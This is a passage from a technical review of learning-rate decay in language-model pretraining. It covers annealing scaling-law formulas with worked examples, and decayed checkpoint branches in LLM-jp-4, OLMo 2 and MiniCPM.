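For each decay shape, they repeated the run with the same data in different orders and split the remaining loss into two parts. *Variance* is the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of a single model made by averaging their weights. *Bias* is the loss of that averaged model minus the loss of a reference model, which is an average of nine much longer runs. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had lower bias and higher variance than shapes that lowered it early, because the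 model travelled further but ended up in a more random place.

The best shapes had a low total of the two. One was the one-minus-square-root decay. Another, which cut the rate at once to 70% of its stable value and then lowered it linearly to zero, did at least as well, so the square root is not special. The quadratic example also supports an immediate cut, though a deeper one.

AdamW's settings mattered about as much as the shape of the decay. β₁ and β₂ control how long the optimizer's running averages of gradients and squared gradients last. When Dremov and colleagues lengthened both averages, the worst shape did about as well as the best shape had at the usual settings. A higher β₂ generally helped. The gain from decay therefore depends on the shape and the optimizer settings as well as the checkpoint, and two branches decayed from the same weights, with the same data and number of steps,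 can end at noticeably different losses.

They also mapped the loss in two directions, one from the checkpoint to the finished model and the other along ten ordinary optimizer steps. The two directions were almost at right angles. The maps showed a valley at the start of the decay, a fainter one halfway through, and a simple basin by the end. This is some of the most direct evidence for the valley, but a two-dimensional slice can miss a great deal.

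### Does decay only reveal what the model has learned?

If decay only removed noise, a checkpoint taken before decay would already contain the finished model's progress, apart from anything learned from new data. Song, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Through the River*, provide the best evidence for this view. They compared ordinary AdamW with a schedule-free version, which keeps the learning rate constant and outputs a running average of past weights. They then ran a short AdamW decay from checkpoints of both 124-million-parameter runs, starting at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is a tenth of the ordinary run's stable rate and too low for the model to travel far down the river.

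The loss of the ordinary checkpoints dropped sharply, while the loss of the schedule-free checkpoints barely changed, apparently because they were already near the river. When Song and colleagues chose a poor momentum setting for the schedule-free run, the loss of its checkpoints dropped too. Much of the gain therefore requires little further travel, and averaging past weights can produce it without decaying the learning rate.

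But the model does continue downstream during decay. Standard WSD discards this progress, because the main run resumes from the undecayed checkpoint. Wen and colleagues instead continued from the decayed model and returned straight to the high learning rate. They tested this method on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. For the same total compute, it matched or slightly beat standard WSD in all but one comparison, an early one with the smallest model. At least some of what the models learned during decay therefore lasted after the rate went back up.

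The distinction between revealing and learning is also not sharp. In the one-dimensional example, x is in effect a weighted average of the estimates of the minimum from roughly the last 1/(ηh) batches, which is 10 batches at η = 0.1 and 100 at η = 0.01. A lower rate lets the model combine evidence from more batches. The main run had already processed plenty of this evidence, but no single undecayed checkpoint retained it.

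Wen and colleagues suggest that this matters most for text with many plausible continuations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on an invented language in which nearly all residents of some cities had the same name, while names in other cities varied widely. Decay tended to help more in cities with more varied names (correlation 0.39), and in the predictable cities the loss ended slightly higher than at a constant rate. They infer that predictable facts lie along the river, and that the model learns them better at high rates. But uncertain words can't be the only source of steep walls, because Belloni and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier.

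Evidence about real facts points partly the other way. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked when language models trained with a cosine schedule picked up facts, and the largest share came in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Some of those facts may already have been in the weights, with too much noise for the model to answer correctly, so this result alone doesn't show new learning. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on newer text at nine learning rates. The model's scores on factual questions, including ones about events after its original data ended, peaked at a rate of about 0.00003, a tenth of the highest rate tested, and collapsed at higher rates. So models can learn new facts at fairly low rates, although a finished model may behave differently from one still in pretraining.

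Dremov and colleagues found that text from the last steps of a decay had very little effect on the finished model, because the learning rate was close to zero by then. New facts would have to appear in the training data earlier in the decay.

A more decisive experiment would insert invented facts into the decay-phase data and train two copies of the model on it, one with a decaying learning rate and one with a constant rate. Noise could hide facts that the constant-rate copy had learned, so that copy would need a short, low-rate decay on text without those facts before the two were compared. Equal accuracy on the facts would then suggest that the low rate had no special role in learning them, while a remaining advantage for the first copy would suggest that the low rate helped the model store them.

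Averaging checkpoints from before the decay would provide a second test. Averaging uses no new data, so any benchmark gain that it reproduces must have come from earlier training. Most existing experiments measure only loss, and Dremov and colleagues say that it remains unclear what changes inside the model during decay. The answer affects how much compute developers need to forecast a finished model's performance. Averaging may be enough to predict gains that come from removing noise, but only a decayed branch trained on the right data can show what the model would learn during the decay.

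## The annealing scaling law: predicting the size of the drop

A decayed branch shows what one checkpoint would become, but every branch costs a training run. A formula for the loss under any learning-rate schedule would let developers calculate the drop instead. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed one with only four fitted constants:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

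L(s) is the loss at step s on validation text, which the model does not train on. S₁ and S₂ depend only on the schedule, so anyone can calculate them before training starts. L₀, A, α and C are positive constants that depend on the model, the data and the training settings.

### The two sums

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates up to step s:

S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s

S₁ represents how far training has moved the weights. At a constant learning rate, S₁ is proportional to the number of steps, so A × S₁^(−α) becomes the usual power law, in which each further improvement takes more training than the last.

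S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen, with a delay. Its ingredient is a running total, m, of the reductions at each step:

m_i = λ × m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

The factor λ, slightly below 1, makes old reductions fade from m. Tissue and colleagues use λ = 0.999 throughout. A single cut of size Δ then adds Δ to S₂ immediately, 0.999Δ at the next step, and so on. The sum approaches 1,000Δ and reaches about 63% of that after 1,000 steps. If the learning rate never changes, S₂ is zero. If the rate goes back up, S₂ falls and the predicted loss rises.

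Tissue and colleagues based the delay on an experiment in which they lowered the learning rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. Changing AdamW's β₂ made almost no difference to this delay, and they leave its cause open. In the river-valley picture, some delay is expected because the weights need time to settle after each cut in the rate.

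They fit the constants by minimising the Huber loss, an error measure that limits the influence of outliers, between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They use every recorded point on a loss curve, whereas the Chinchilla approach uses only the last point of each run. By their count, collecting 100 data points for a Chinchilla-style fit would take 5.05 million training steps with cosine schedules, while a single 50,000-step run provides more than enough points for their fit.

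The main test used a 594-million-parameter model. Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, and then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules, including WSD and one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at a loss of 2.7. In a longer test, 30,000-step runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the decay phase of a 350,000-step run on 1.4 trillion tokens.

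Hägele and colleagues had found that one-minus-square-root decay beat the alternatives across decay lengths. The formula predicted the same for a decay over the last 10% of the run, but it predicted that a cosine-shaped decay would do better over the last 50%. Tissue and colleagues trained models for 50,000 steps to check, and the order did reverse. Few developers would spend half a run on decay, but the result supports the formula, because one that only interpolated between familiar schedules could easily have missed the reversal.

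### A worked example

For the 594-million-parameter model, the fitted formula is

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

The example is a WSD run of 60,000 steps, with about 4 million tokens per step (about 240 billion in total). After a short warmup, the learning rate stays at its peak of 0.0002 until the last 6,000 steps, when it falls linearly to zero. The calculation treats the warmup as if it ran at the peak rate, as Tissue and colleagues do.

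When decay begins at step 54,000, S₁ is 54,000 × 0.0002 = 10.8 and S₂ is zero. During the decay, the average rate is half the peak, so S₁ grows by only 0.6. Each step cuts the rate by 0.0002/6,000. If every cut had taken full effect, S₂ would reach 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2, but it ends at 0.167 because the most recent cuts have not.

| Point in the run | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | 6.0 | 0 | 2.788 |
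| Step 54,000, decay begins | 10.8 | 0 | 2.744 |
| Step 60,000, constant rate throughout | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| Step 60,000, after decay | 11.4 | 0.167 | 2.672 |

The loss falls by 0.116 from the middle of the run to the end, and 0.072 of that fall (62%) comes in the decay phase, the last 6,000 of those 30,000 steps. The decay itself accounts for 0.065 of the 0.072. Someone who extended the curve from step 54,000 would predict less than a tenth of the drop that actually follows.

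For the loss to reach 2.672 at a constant learning rate, the power-law term would have to shrink to 0.044. That requires S₁ ≈ 63, or about 315,000 steps and 1.26 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the decay used 24 billion tokens to lower the loss as much as about a trillion further tokens would have at the full rate.

That figure needs care, and not only because 315,000 steps is nearly 16 times the length of the runs that Tissue and colleagues used to fit these constants. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fitted formula is

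L = 2.788 + 0.906 × S₁^(−0.416) − 0.254 × S₂

With that model's peak rate of 0.0006, a 350,000-step run with a 10% linear decay should end at a loss of about 2.740. This is below 2.788, the lowest loss the formula allows at a constant rate, so no number of extra tokens would make up for skipping the decay. L₀ must therefore include both the unpredictability of the text and the loss from weights that keep bouncing around at the peak rate, which more training does not remove. For the smaller model, extra tokens would stop being able to replace the decay in a run of about 124,000 steps. "Worth a trillion tokens" describes one run of one length, and the equivalent number of tokens grows without limit as runs get longer.

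In the same example, doubling the length of the decay to 12,000 steps lowers the final loss by another 0.003, which is less than the formula's typical error.

### The multi-power law

The formula is wrong when the learning rate drops to zero too early. If the run above cut its rate straight to zero at step 54,000 and kept it there, the weights would stop moving and the loss would remain at 2.744. But S₂ would keep growing because of the delayed effect of the cut, so the formula would predict a final loss of 2.662, lower than with the real decay. Tissue and colleagues knew of the problem and tried multiplying each m by a power of the current learning rate. The fitted exponent was close to zero, so they kept the simpler version.

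Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replace S₂ with a term that measures the delay differently. They began with schedules that have two constant stages, such as one that ran at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then at 0.00009. They compared its loss with that of a constant-rate run at points where the two had the same sum of learning rates, so that any difference came from the cut itself. The difference grew quickly at first, then ever more slowly towards about 0.09. A power law fitted this curve better than the exponential that a fading memory implies.

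They then treated an ordinary decay as a long series of small cuts and added up the effects:

L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B × Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) × G_k

G_k = 1 − (1 + C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k)^(−β)

S_W is the sum of the learning rates during warmup, S₁ is the sum since the end of warmup, and S_k is the sum from step k to the current step. G_k is the share of the full effect of the cut at step k that has occurred so far, which starts near 0 and approaches 1. Because S_k adds up learning rates and not steps, further steps at a learning rate of zero bring no benefit. This formula adds three constants to fit (β, γ and a second scale factor) but removes λ.

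For the main test, Luo and colleagues trained models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. At each size, they fitted the law to three runs: a constant and a cosine schedule of 24,000 steps, and a two-stage schedule of 16,000 steps. They then predicted the curves of two-stage runs with different second rates, constant and cosine runs three times as long, and two kinds of WSD run, a schedule the fit had not included.

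| Model size | Average error in loss, Tissue and colleagues' law | Average error in loss, multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.001, so both laws are close to the best possible accuracy. Their errors are also much smaller than a typical drop in loss from decay. The multi-power law is modestly more accurate on ordinary schedules, but the simpler formula would do for a rough forecast.

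The difference matters more when the formula is used to choose the schedule. Luo and colleagues prove that the schedule with the lowest predicted loss under the earlier law is degenerate, as the example of the sudden cut to zero suggests. Minimising the multi-power law's prediction instead gave a long constant stretch followed by a decay to almost zero, much like WSD, even though the law had not been fitted to any schedule of that kind. The decay roughly followed (1 − u)^1.5, where u is the completed fraction of the decay phase. In real training runs, these schedules beat cosine by more than 0.02 in loss and also outperformed WSD schedules with a tuned decay length. This is a harder test than predicting a few curves, because a search over thousands of learning rates tends to exploit any error in the formula.

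The law was somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates and in long runs. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because of their simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that a cut's effect does not depend on the learning rates before it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, revise the formula differently. They object that the original assumes a fixed batch size and that its running total can be unstable to calculate. They replace S₂ with a term that rescales learning-rate changes the way Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, rescales gradients. Tissue and colleagues had tried something similar and called the results "a mess", but Wang and colleagues found it more stable than the original.

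The law was tested at 50, 100 and 500 million parameters by fitting it to one schedule and predicting the loss under the other. The errors were 0.23% to 0.46% when predicting cosine from WSD, and 0.41% to 0.80% when predicting WSD from cosine. A developer who has old cosine runs and is planning a first WSD run needs the second prediction, which is harder. At a loss of 3, an error of 0.8% is 0.024, about a third of the drop in the worked example.

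### Does the drop have a fixed size?

The formula would not need S₂ if decay always lowered the loss by the same percentage. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage was nearly constant for diffusion language models, which learn to restore text in which some tokens have been masked or replaced at random, and can fill in many positions at once. They needed 510 training runs to cover different model sizes, batch sizes and kinds of noise. Leaving out the decay let them use each run in place of every shorter one.

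To check that this was safe, von Rütte and colleagues trained models of 25 and 85 million parameters with and without learning-rate decay over the last 20% of steps. Decay improved the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points, and left the best batch size and learning rate almost unchanged. The same percentage fitted their runs at 3 and 10 billion parameters, but the evidence at that scale is weaker because they had no constant-rate copies of those runs and instead estimated the undecayed loss by extending the curve from just before the decay.

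The worked example gives a very close figure to this, 2.4%. But the formula for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has a higher peak learning rate, implies a gain of about 5.1%, and Grigorev's 70-million-parameter run with a 20% decay gained 2.0%. The constant factor therefore seems to depend on the training recipe. Within one recipe, a developer can measure the factor on small models and apply it to a large one. If the same factor holds for every run in a comparison, decay also leaves their ranking by loss unchanged, though the EvoLM and ArchSpace runs covered later show that drops can differ by setting.

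Tissue and colleagues found that larger models gained more from decay, and multiplied the S₂ term by N^γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is positive. If the drop were a constant percentage of the loss, it would instead get slightly smaller in absolute terms as models grow and their loss falls. The results may disagree because von Rütte and colleagues scaled the network with a method meant to keep the same learning rate optimal at every size.

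Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, extend the law to models that train on both text and images, with up to 3.5 billion parameters. They add a term to their own formula for the constant-rate loss:

L = L_flat − H × N^(−ζ) × g(R) × S₂

R is the share of training tokens that come from image data, and g(R) adjusts the drop for that mix. They fit the constants separately for each kind of validation data. For text, ζ is negative, so the drop grows with model size, as Tissue and colleagues had found. Decay also recovers much of the text performance that a model loses when it trains mostly on images and captions. For captions, ζ is about zero, so the drop is about the same at every model size, though it shrinks slightly as R approaches 1. The same decay can therefore lower a model's loss by different amounts on different validation sets, which a single percentage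 for "the loss" may hide.

*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the whole loss curve across model sizes. It builds on the observation that suitably rescaled loss curves from models of different sizes nearly coincide if the runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters and the same schedule shape, and if the peak rate is adjusted to the length of the run. The shared curve includes a part proportional to the current learning rate, much as in the river-valley model. From runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, Bu and colleagues predicted the validation loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% at every point. That is impressive for a model left out of the fit, but an error of 0.5% on a loss of 2.7 is 0.014, a fifth of the drop in the worked example.

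### From loss to benchmark scores

All these formulas assume the data mix stays the same. Tissue and colleagues state this as a condition and leave changes in the data to future work. If a developer switches to better data when the decay begins, the constants fitted during the stable phase apply to a mix the model no longer trains on. The forecast is still useful as an estimate of the effect decay alone would have had.

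A correct loss forecast may also be of little use for predicting a particular ability. Liew and colleagues varied when a 1-billion-parameter model started to train on images, keeping the total data fixed. Moving the start from the earliest point to a much later one lowered the caption loss from 0.966 to 0.903, a drop about as large as the one in the worked example. Accuracy on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, rose only from 70.6% to 70.9%. The text loss was higher with the later start, and they suggest that the questions require both image and text skills.

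Conversely, a small, smooth improvement in loss can produce a sudden rise in a score. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens during training. A token's loss typically stays high, drops sharply once the model learns the relevant pattern, and then levels off. The average is smooth because these drops happen at different times for different tokens. If a benchmark depends on a small group of tokens whose losses drop at about the same time, its score can jump while the average loss curve stays smooth.

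Scoring rules can create a jump even when every token improves gradually. Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The chance of success is

p^k = exp(−k × loss per step)

so any drop in the loss per step is multiplied by k before it affects the score. Suppose that decay raises p from 92% to 97%, which lowers the loss per step from 0.083 to 0.030.

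| Steps in the task | Score before decay | Score after decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 97% |
| 10 | 43% | 74% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 4.8% |

A checkpoint from before the decay would almost always fail the 50-step task, while the finished model would succeed more than one time in five. Halfway through the drop in loss, the score would still be only 5.8%, so most of the rise would come late in the decay. On a 1-step task built from the same skill, the score would rise five points with no jump.

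The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't go back and correct them. Both assumptions are too simple for models that check their own work, and such checking would weaken the effect. The calculation also assumes that decay improves the decisive steps, but the average loss is a poor guide to whether it does. If such steps made up 2% of the validation tokens, the improvement from 92% to 97% would lower the average loss by only 0.001, about as much as a change of random seed. Conversely, the loss could drop by 0.065 without changing the score if most of the drop came from better probabilities for words with many acceptable alternatives, as Wen and colleagues' account of the valley walls would suggest.

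For a long task, the probability of each correct step on an undecayed checkpoint is therefore more informative than a score near zero. A developer can use it to see how close the model is to the range where the score rises steeply, but estimating how far decay will move the model still requires a decayed run on similar tasks.

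## LLM-jp-4: decayed branches from a 10-trillion-token run

The developers of LLM-jp-4 made several decayed runs while their main run was still in progress. LLM-jp is an open research community of more than 2,600 people, organised by the National Institute of Informatics, which announced the models in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. The technical report by Liu and colleagues describes two models. The dense model has 8.6 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. The mixture-of-experts model has 32 billion, but each token passes through only 8 of its 128 experts, so about 3.8 billion are active at a time. Each model trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, 6.3 trillion in Phase 1 and 4.2 trillion in Phase 2.

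### Why the team rejected cosine

Two known drawbacks of the cosine schedule mattered for LLM-jp-4 because the team might still change the number of training tokens and wanted to compare checkpoints at several token counts. The team also expected better data to become available during the run.

Jun Suzuki leads LLM-jp's model-building group. In the talk *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習* ("Pretraining and Mid-Training of Large Language Models"), Suzuki (2025) explained that WSD was meant to make pretraining easier to manage, not to improve the model. Suzuki also described two drawbacks of WSD, which are that a long stretch at a high learning rate can cause loss spikes, and that it is hard to predict how good the model will be because the loss stays high throughout the stable phase.

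Before the main run, the team compared WSD with cosine in smaller-scale runs of 100,000 steps. Suzuki shows WSD decays starting at steps 80,000, 90,000 and 95,000. The longest decay, which took 20,000 steps, finished with a lower loss than cosine. The length of the decay mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at a tenth of its peak. Hägele and colleagues had found that the final rate explained part of WSD's advantage over cosine, so the importance of the final rate seems to vary between set-ups.

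The team then extended the test to 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens. Long decays beat cosine on loss and on average benchmark scores in Japanese and English. Results kept improving as the decay got longer, whereas in the 2024 experiments the benefit levelled off once the decay took up 10% to 20% of the run. Liu and colleagues do not state the range of lengths they tried at this scale, so their longest decay may have been too short to reach that point. They give no figures for the size of the advantage. Suzuki summarized the result more cautiously, saying that WSD could do about as well as cosine.

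For the dense model's Phase 1, the team chose a one-minus-square-root decay to zero over 100,000 steps, regardless of how long the main run had lasted. Judging by the pilot tests, a longer decay might have produced somewhat better models.

### How the branches worked

The dense model's learning rate rose to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and then stayed there. To get a completed model at step 1 million, the team copied the main run at about step 900,000 and trained the copy for 100,000 more steps while lowering its rate to zero. The main run continued at the full rate. The team produced completed models at steps 2 million and 3 million the same way.

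Liu and colleagues also describe a side branch in Phase 2, which they used to plan mid-training. The table lists all the decays they report for the dense model's pretraining, with token counts calculated from step counts and batch sizes.

| Decay ended at | Decay began at | Tokens in the decay | Share of tokens so far | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1T tokens | 1.9T | 0.21T | 10% | Tracking progress |
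| 4.2T | 4.0T | 0.21T | 5% | Tracking progress |
| 6.3T | 6.1T | 0.21T | 3.3% | Final Phase 1 checkpoint |
| 8.4T | 8.0T | 0.42T | 5% | Mid-training trials |
| 10.5T | 10.1T | 0.42T | 4% | Final Phase 2 checkpoint |

The three Phase 1 branches share the same warmup and constant-rate history, and their decays were equally long, so comparing them is a much fairer test of what two trillion more tokens add than comparing three points on a cosine schedule.

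In all three, benchmark scores rose rapidly once the decay began. The decay halves the learning rate within the first 25,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, which may have contributed to the speed of the rise. Liu and colleagues plot the scores but do not list them, so their text shows the direction and speed of the gain but not its size. LLM-jp's *Release* page links to checkpoints of both base models. If these include matching checkpoints from before and after a decay, other researchers could measure the gain.

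For the branches that ended at 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens, the gap between the main run and the branch is the gain due to decay. Hu and colleagues made the same comparison in a small experiment, but the model here is over 200 times as large.

The branches were also usable as models. A team at Hitachi (2025) started from an instruction-tuned version of the 4.2-trillion-token branch and trained it further on mathematics, first on about 20 billion tokens of text and then on about 3 billion tokens of questions and answers. The model's score on the team's development problems rose by 25 points.

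### From Phase 1 to Phase 2

In standard WSD, developers set the decayed branch aside and continue from the undecayed checkpoint. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues chose the branch that ended at 6.3 trillion tokens as the final Phase 1 checkpoint and started Phase 2 from "the corresponding Phase 1 checkpoint". This probably means that they continued from the decayed model and raised its learning rate back to 0.0003. Wen and colleagues had found that this works about as well as standard WSD, though only in much smaller models.

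The data changed at the same point. For Phase 2, the team replaced an older code collection with a larger one and added 67 billion tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages. Code rose from about 8% to 15% of the mix, and dedicated mathematics collections from about 1% to 3%, according to the sampling weights Liu and colleagues list. The dense model's batch size also quadrupled.

Phase 2 scores improved only gradually until the decay began at about 10.1 trillion tokens, then rose sharply. GSM8K and a version of BBH in which the model writes out its reasoning improved the most. Liu and colleagues give one set of sampling weights for each phase and mention no further change when the decay began. The richer mix had already been in use for about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a simultaneous switch to better data does not explain the rise. Liu and colleagues describe no comparison run that kept the learning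 rate constant over this last stretch, so the effect of the decay can't be separated exactly from that of the extra tokens. But if scores had continued to rise at their earlier pace, the last 0.42 trillion tokens would have added little.

BBH and GSM8K problems often take several steps, so large jumps on them are not surprising. But the pretraining corpus included GSM8K data, presumably from its training split, at the highest sampling weight. By those weights, the model had gone through that data more than three times by the end of Phase 2. This exposure doesn't explain why the score jumped during the decay, since the data was there all along, but it makes the jump a poor guide to how much a model not trained on GSM8K data would gain.

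The larger batches complicate the river-valley explanation somewhat. A batch four times as large averages out more of the gradient noise, so at the same learning rate the model should have been closer to the river in Phase 2, and decay should have had less noise to remove. Scores still rose sharply, which could be because the Phase 2 decay lasted for twice as many tokens, or because even a small drop in loss can raise scores a lot on multi-step tasks. It is hard to say more without the loss values.

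The next stage, mid-training, shows that not every sudden rise in scores should be attributed to learning-rate decay. It started from the decayed Phase 2 checkpoint and used a mix that was half pretraining data and half material such as instructions with answers, worked mathematics and code. Scores on BBH and GSM8K rose rapidly during the initial ramp-up, while the learning rate was increasing, most likely because of the new data. The jump in GSM8K alone would not have been enough to tell whether new data or decay had caused it. GSM8K scores then declined during the rest of mid-training and recovered in post-training.

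### What the branches cost

A Phase 1 branch of the dense model used about 0.21 trillion tokens (100,000 steps × 512 sequences × 4,096 tokens), or 3.3% of that phase. The mixture-of-experts model's decay took half as many steps with batches twice as large, so it used the same number of tokens. For both models, the Phase 2 decay was

50,000 steps × 2,048 sequences × 4,096 tokens ≈ 0.42 trillion tokens

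which is 10% of Phase 2 and 4% of all pretraining.

The decays that ended at 6.3 and 10.5 trillion tokens were part of the final model's training, assuming that Phase 2 did start from the decayed branch, so they weren't extra work. The dense model's other three branches used 0.84 trillion tokens on top of the main run, or about 8% of its pretraining. Two of those branches only tracked progress, and they used half of that, 0.42 trillion tokens. Training separate models from scratch to 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens would have taken 6.3 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as those two branches.

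In an earlier LLM-jp experiment, Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model on about 338 billion tokens in 107 hours, using 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. At that speed, and allowing for LLM-jp-4's slightly larger size, a Phase 1 branch would take roughly three days on the same machines, compared with about five months for all of pretraining. A team can run the branch alongside the main run if it has spare GPUs, but otherwise it has to pause the main run.

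That is practical for a few milestones but not for every checkpoint. A branch every 0.21 trillion tokens would double the computation needed for training. Averaging checkpoints from the main run takes much less computation but only approximates the result of a branch. The percentages should be similar for a larger model with the same schedule, but the absolute amount of computation grows with the number of active parameters. LLM-jp is also developing a model with 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active. A branch of the same length from that model would take about 3.6 times as much computation as one from the dense 8B model.

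Liu and colleagues spent more tokens on choosing data than on branches. They ran eight trials of 0.21 trillion tokens each, about 1.7 trillion in total, to choose the Phase 2 mix. They then ran 16 more trials of about 0.1 trillion tokens each to plan mid-training. All 16 started from the decayed checkpoint at 8.4 trillion tokens, which they used in place of the final Phase 2 model while the main run was still going.

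### What the main run alone would have suggested

An evaluator who saw only the main run at 2.1 trillion tokens would have underestimated how good a model of this size could be after that much training. Compared with a rival's finished model, the run might have looked further behind than it was.

At 4.2 trillion tokens, the main run's checkpoint had improved but still performed worse than the branch decayed from it. An evaluator who compared this checkpoint with the completed 2.1-trillion-token branch would have been comparing an undecayed model with a decayed one. The missing decay would have offset some of the benefit of two trillion more tokens, and the evaluator could have concluded that further training was hardly worthwhile.

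Shortly before the end of Phase 1, the main run was improving steadily, and an evaluator could not have predicted from this that scores were about to climb quickly. The annealing formula of Tissue and colleagues predicts that the loss rises when the learning rate goes back up, so the model may even have scored worse early in Phase 2 than the checkpoint it started from.

Scores rose sharply at the end of the run, so treating the latest checkpoint as nearly the finished model would have been most serious a mistake at 10 trillion tokens. The assumption would have seemed reasonable then, because about 95% of pretraining was complete and scores were improving only gradually. The error would have been largest on BBH and GSM8K. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities that depend on multi-step reasoning could make the same mistake, which is one reason to consider using decayed branches for safety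 testing.

The team could have partly corrected later main-run scores by measuring the gain from each earlier branch and adding it to them. But the data mix, batch size and decay length all changed between 6.3 and 10.5 trillion tokens. A correction measured in Phase 1 would have shown that the main run's scores were too low, but a new branch from the Phase 2 run would have given a much better estimate of by how much. The team made such a branch, ending at 8.4 trillion tokens, with the same batch size, data mix and decay length as the final Phase 2 decay.

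## OLMo 2 and MiniCPM: separating better data from a lower learning rate

LLM-jp-4's last rise in scores came trillions of tokens after its data had changed. Many developers instead bring in their best data just as the learning rate starts to fall, so the late gain could come from the data, the lower rate or both. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case of mid-training. The Allen Institute for AI used 90–95% of the training compute for OLMo 2, its open model family, on mostly web text, and the rest on a richer mix while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. Nvidia also switched data for Nemotron 3 Super when the learning rate began to fall.

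### Why the best data comes last

Good data is scarce. The OLMo 2 team had 10.7 billion tokens of selected mathematics, compared with 3.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining data. The mathematics would have made up less than 0.3% of the text if spread evenly over the whole run, but it could make up a fifth of a 50-billion-token mid-training run.

Hu and colleagues gave two other reasons for adding some data only late in MiniCPM's training. A WSD run has no fixed length, so a small dataset mixed in from the start might repeat many times. They also expected the model to adapt most closely to the data it trained on while the loss was falling fastest, and they wanted that data to resemble what users would ask.

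Later work supports placing good data late in training, but not at the very end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the losses of finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. Models trained at a constant learning rate fitted the latest batches especially closely. With a linear decay to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end, which fits what Dremov and colleagues found about the last steps of a decay. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) used such measurements to guide data placement. It inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of otherwise similar runs, and validation loss was best when the data went where the final model's loss on its training batches was lowest. Under some schedules, that point comes well before the end.

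The learning-rate schedule can strongly affect how efficiently a model learns from data introduced late in training. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), decaying the learning rate over only the last 10% of training made learning from mathematical text 28 times as data-efficient as decaying it over the whole run.

All this makes it hard to tell what caused a late improvement. *MiniLingua* (Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. Over the last 10% of the run, the researchers lowered the learning rate to zero and used a mix with 30% high-quality text. The loss dropped sharply, and they attribute the drop to the better data. But they don't report a run that switched to the same mix while keeping the learning rate constant.

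They do have evidence that the data mattered. In trial mixes for the decay phase, the test loss was 2.30 with 10% high-quality data and 2.16 with 30%. The 0.14 difference is about twice the gain from decay in the worked example for Tissue and colleagues' formula. The team had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its peak long before the final decay, which probably left less noise to remove. Better data may well have been the larger cause, but the trials can't rule out a contribution from the falling rate.

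Training loss can also fall when the data changes, even if the model hasn't improved, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Only evaluating on a fixed test set avoids this problem.

### The same decay with different data

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the data by running pairs of learning-rate decays from the same checkpoint. In each pair, one decay used only ordinary pretraining data and the other added high-quality text and instruction data. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on 4 billion tokens for the 2.4-billion-parameter model and 6 billion for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, a third run followed the ordinary decay with twice as much fine-tuning.

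| Benchmark | 2.4B, ordinary data | 2.4B, better data | 1.2B, ordinary data | 1.2B, ordinary data, double SFT | 1.2B, better data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.6 | 50.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| C-Eval | 40.0 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 49.1 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| HumanEval | 27.7 | 30.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 24.4 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 32.8 |

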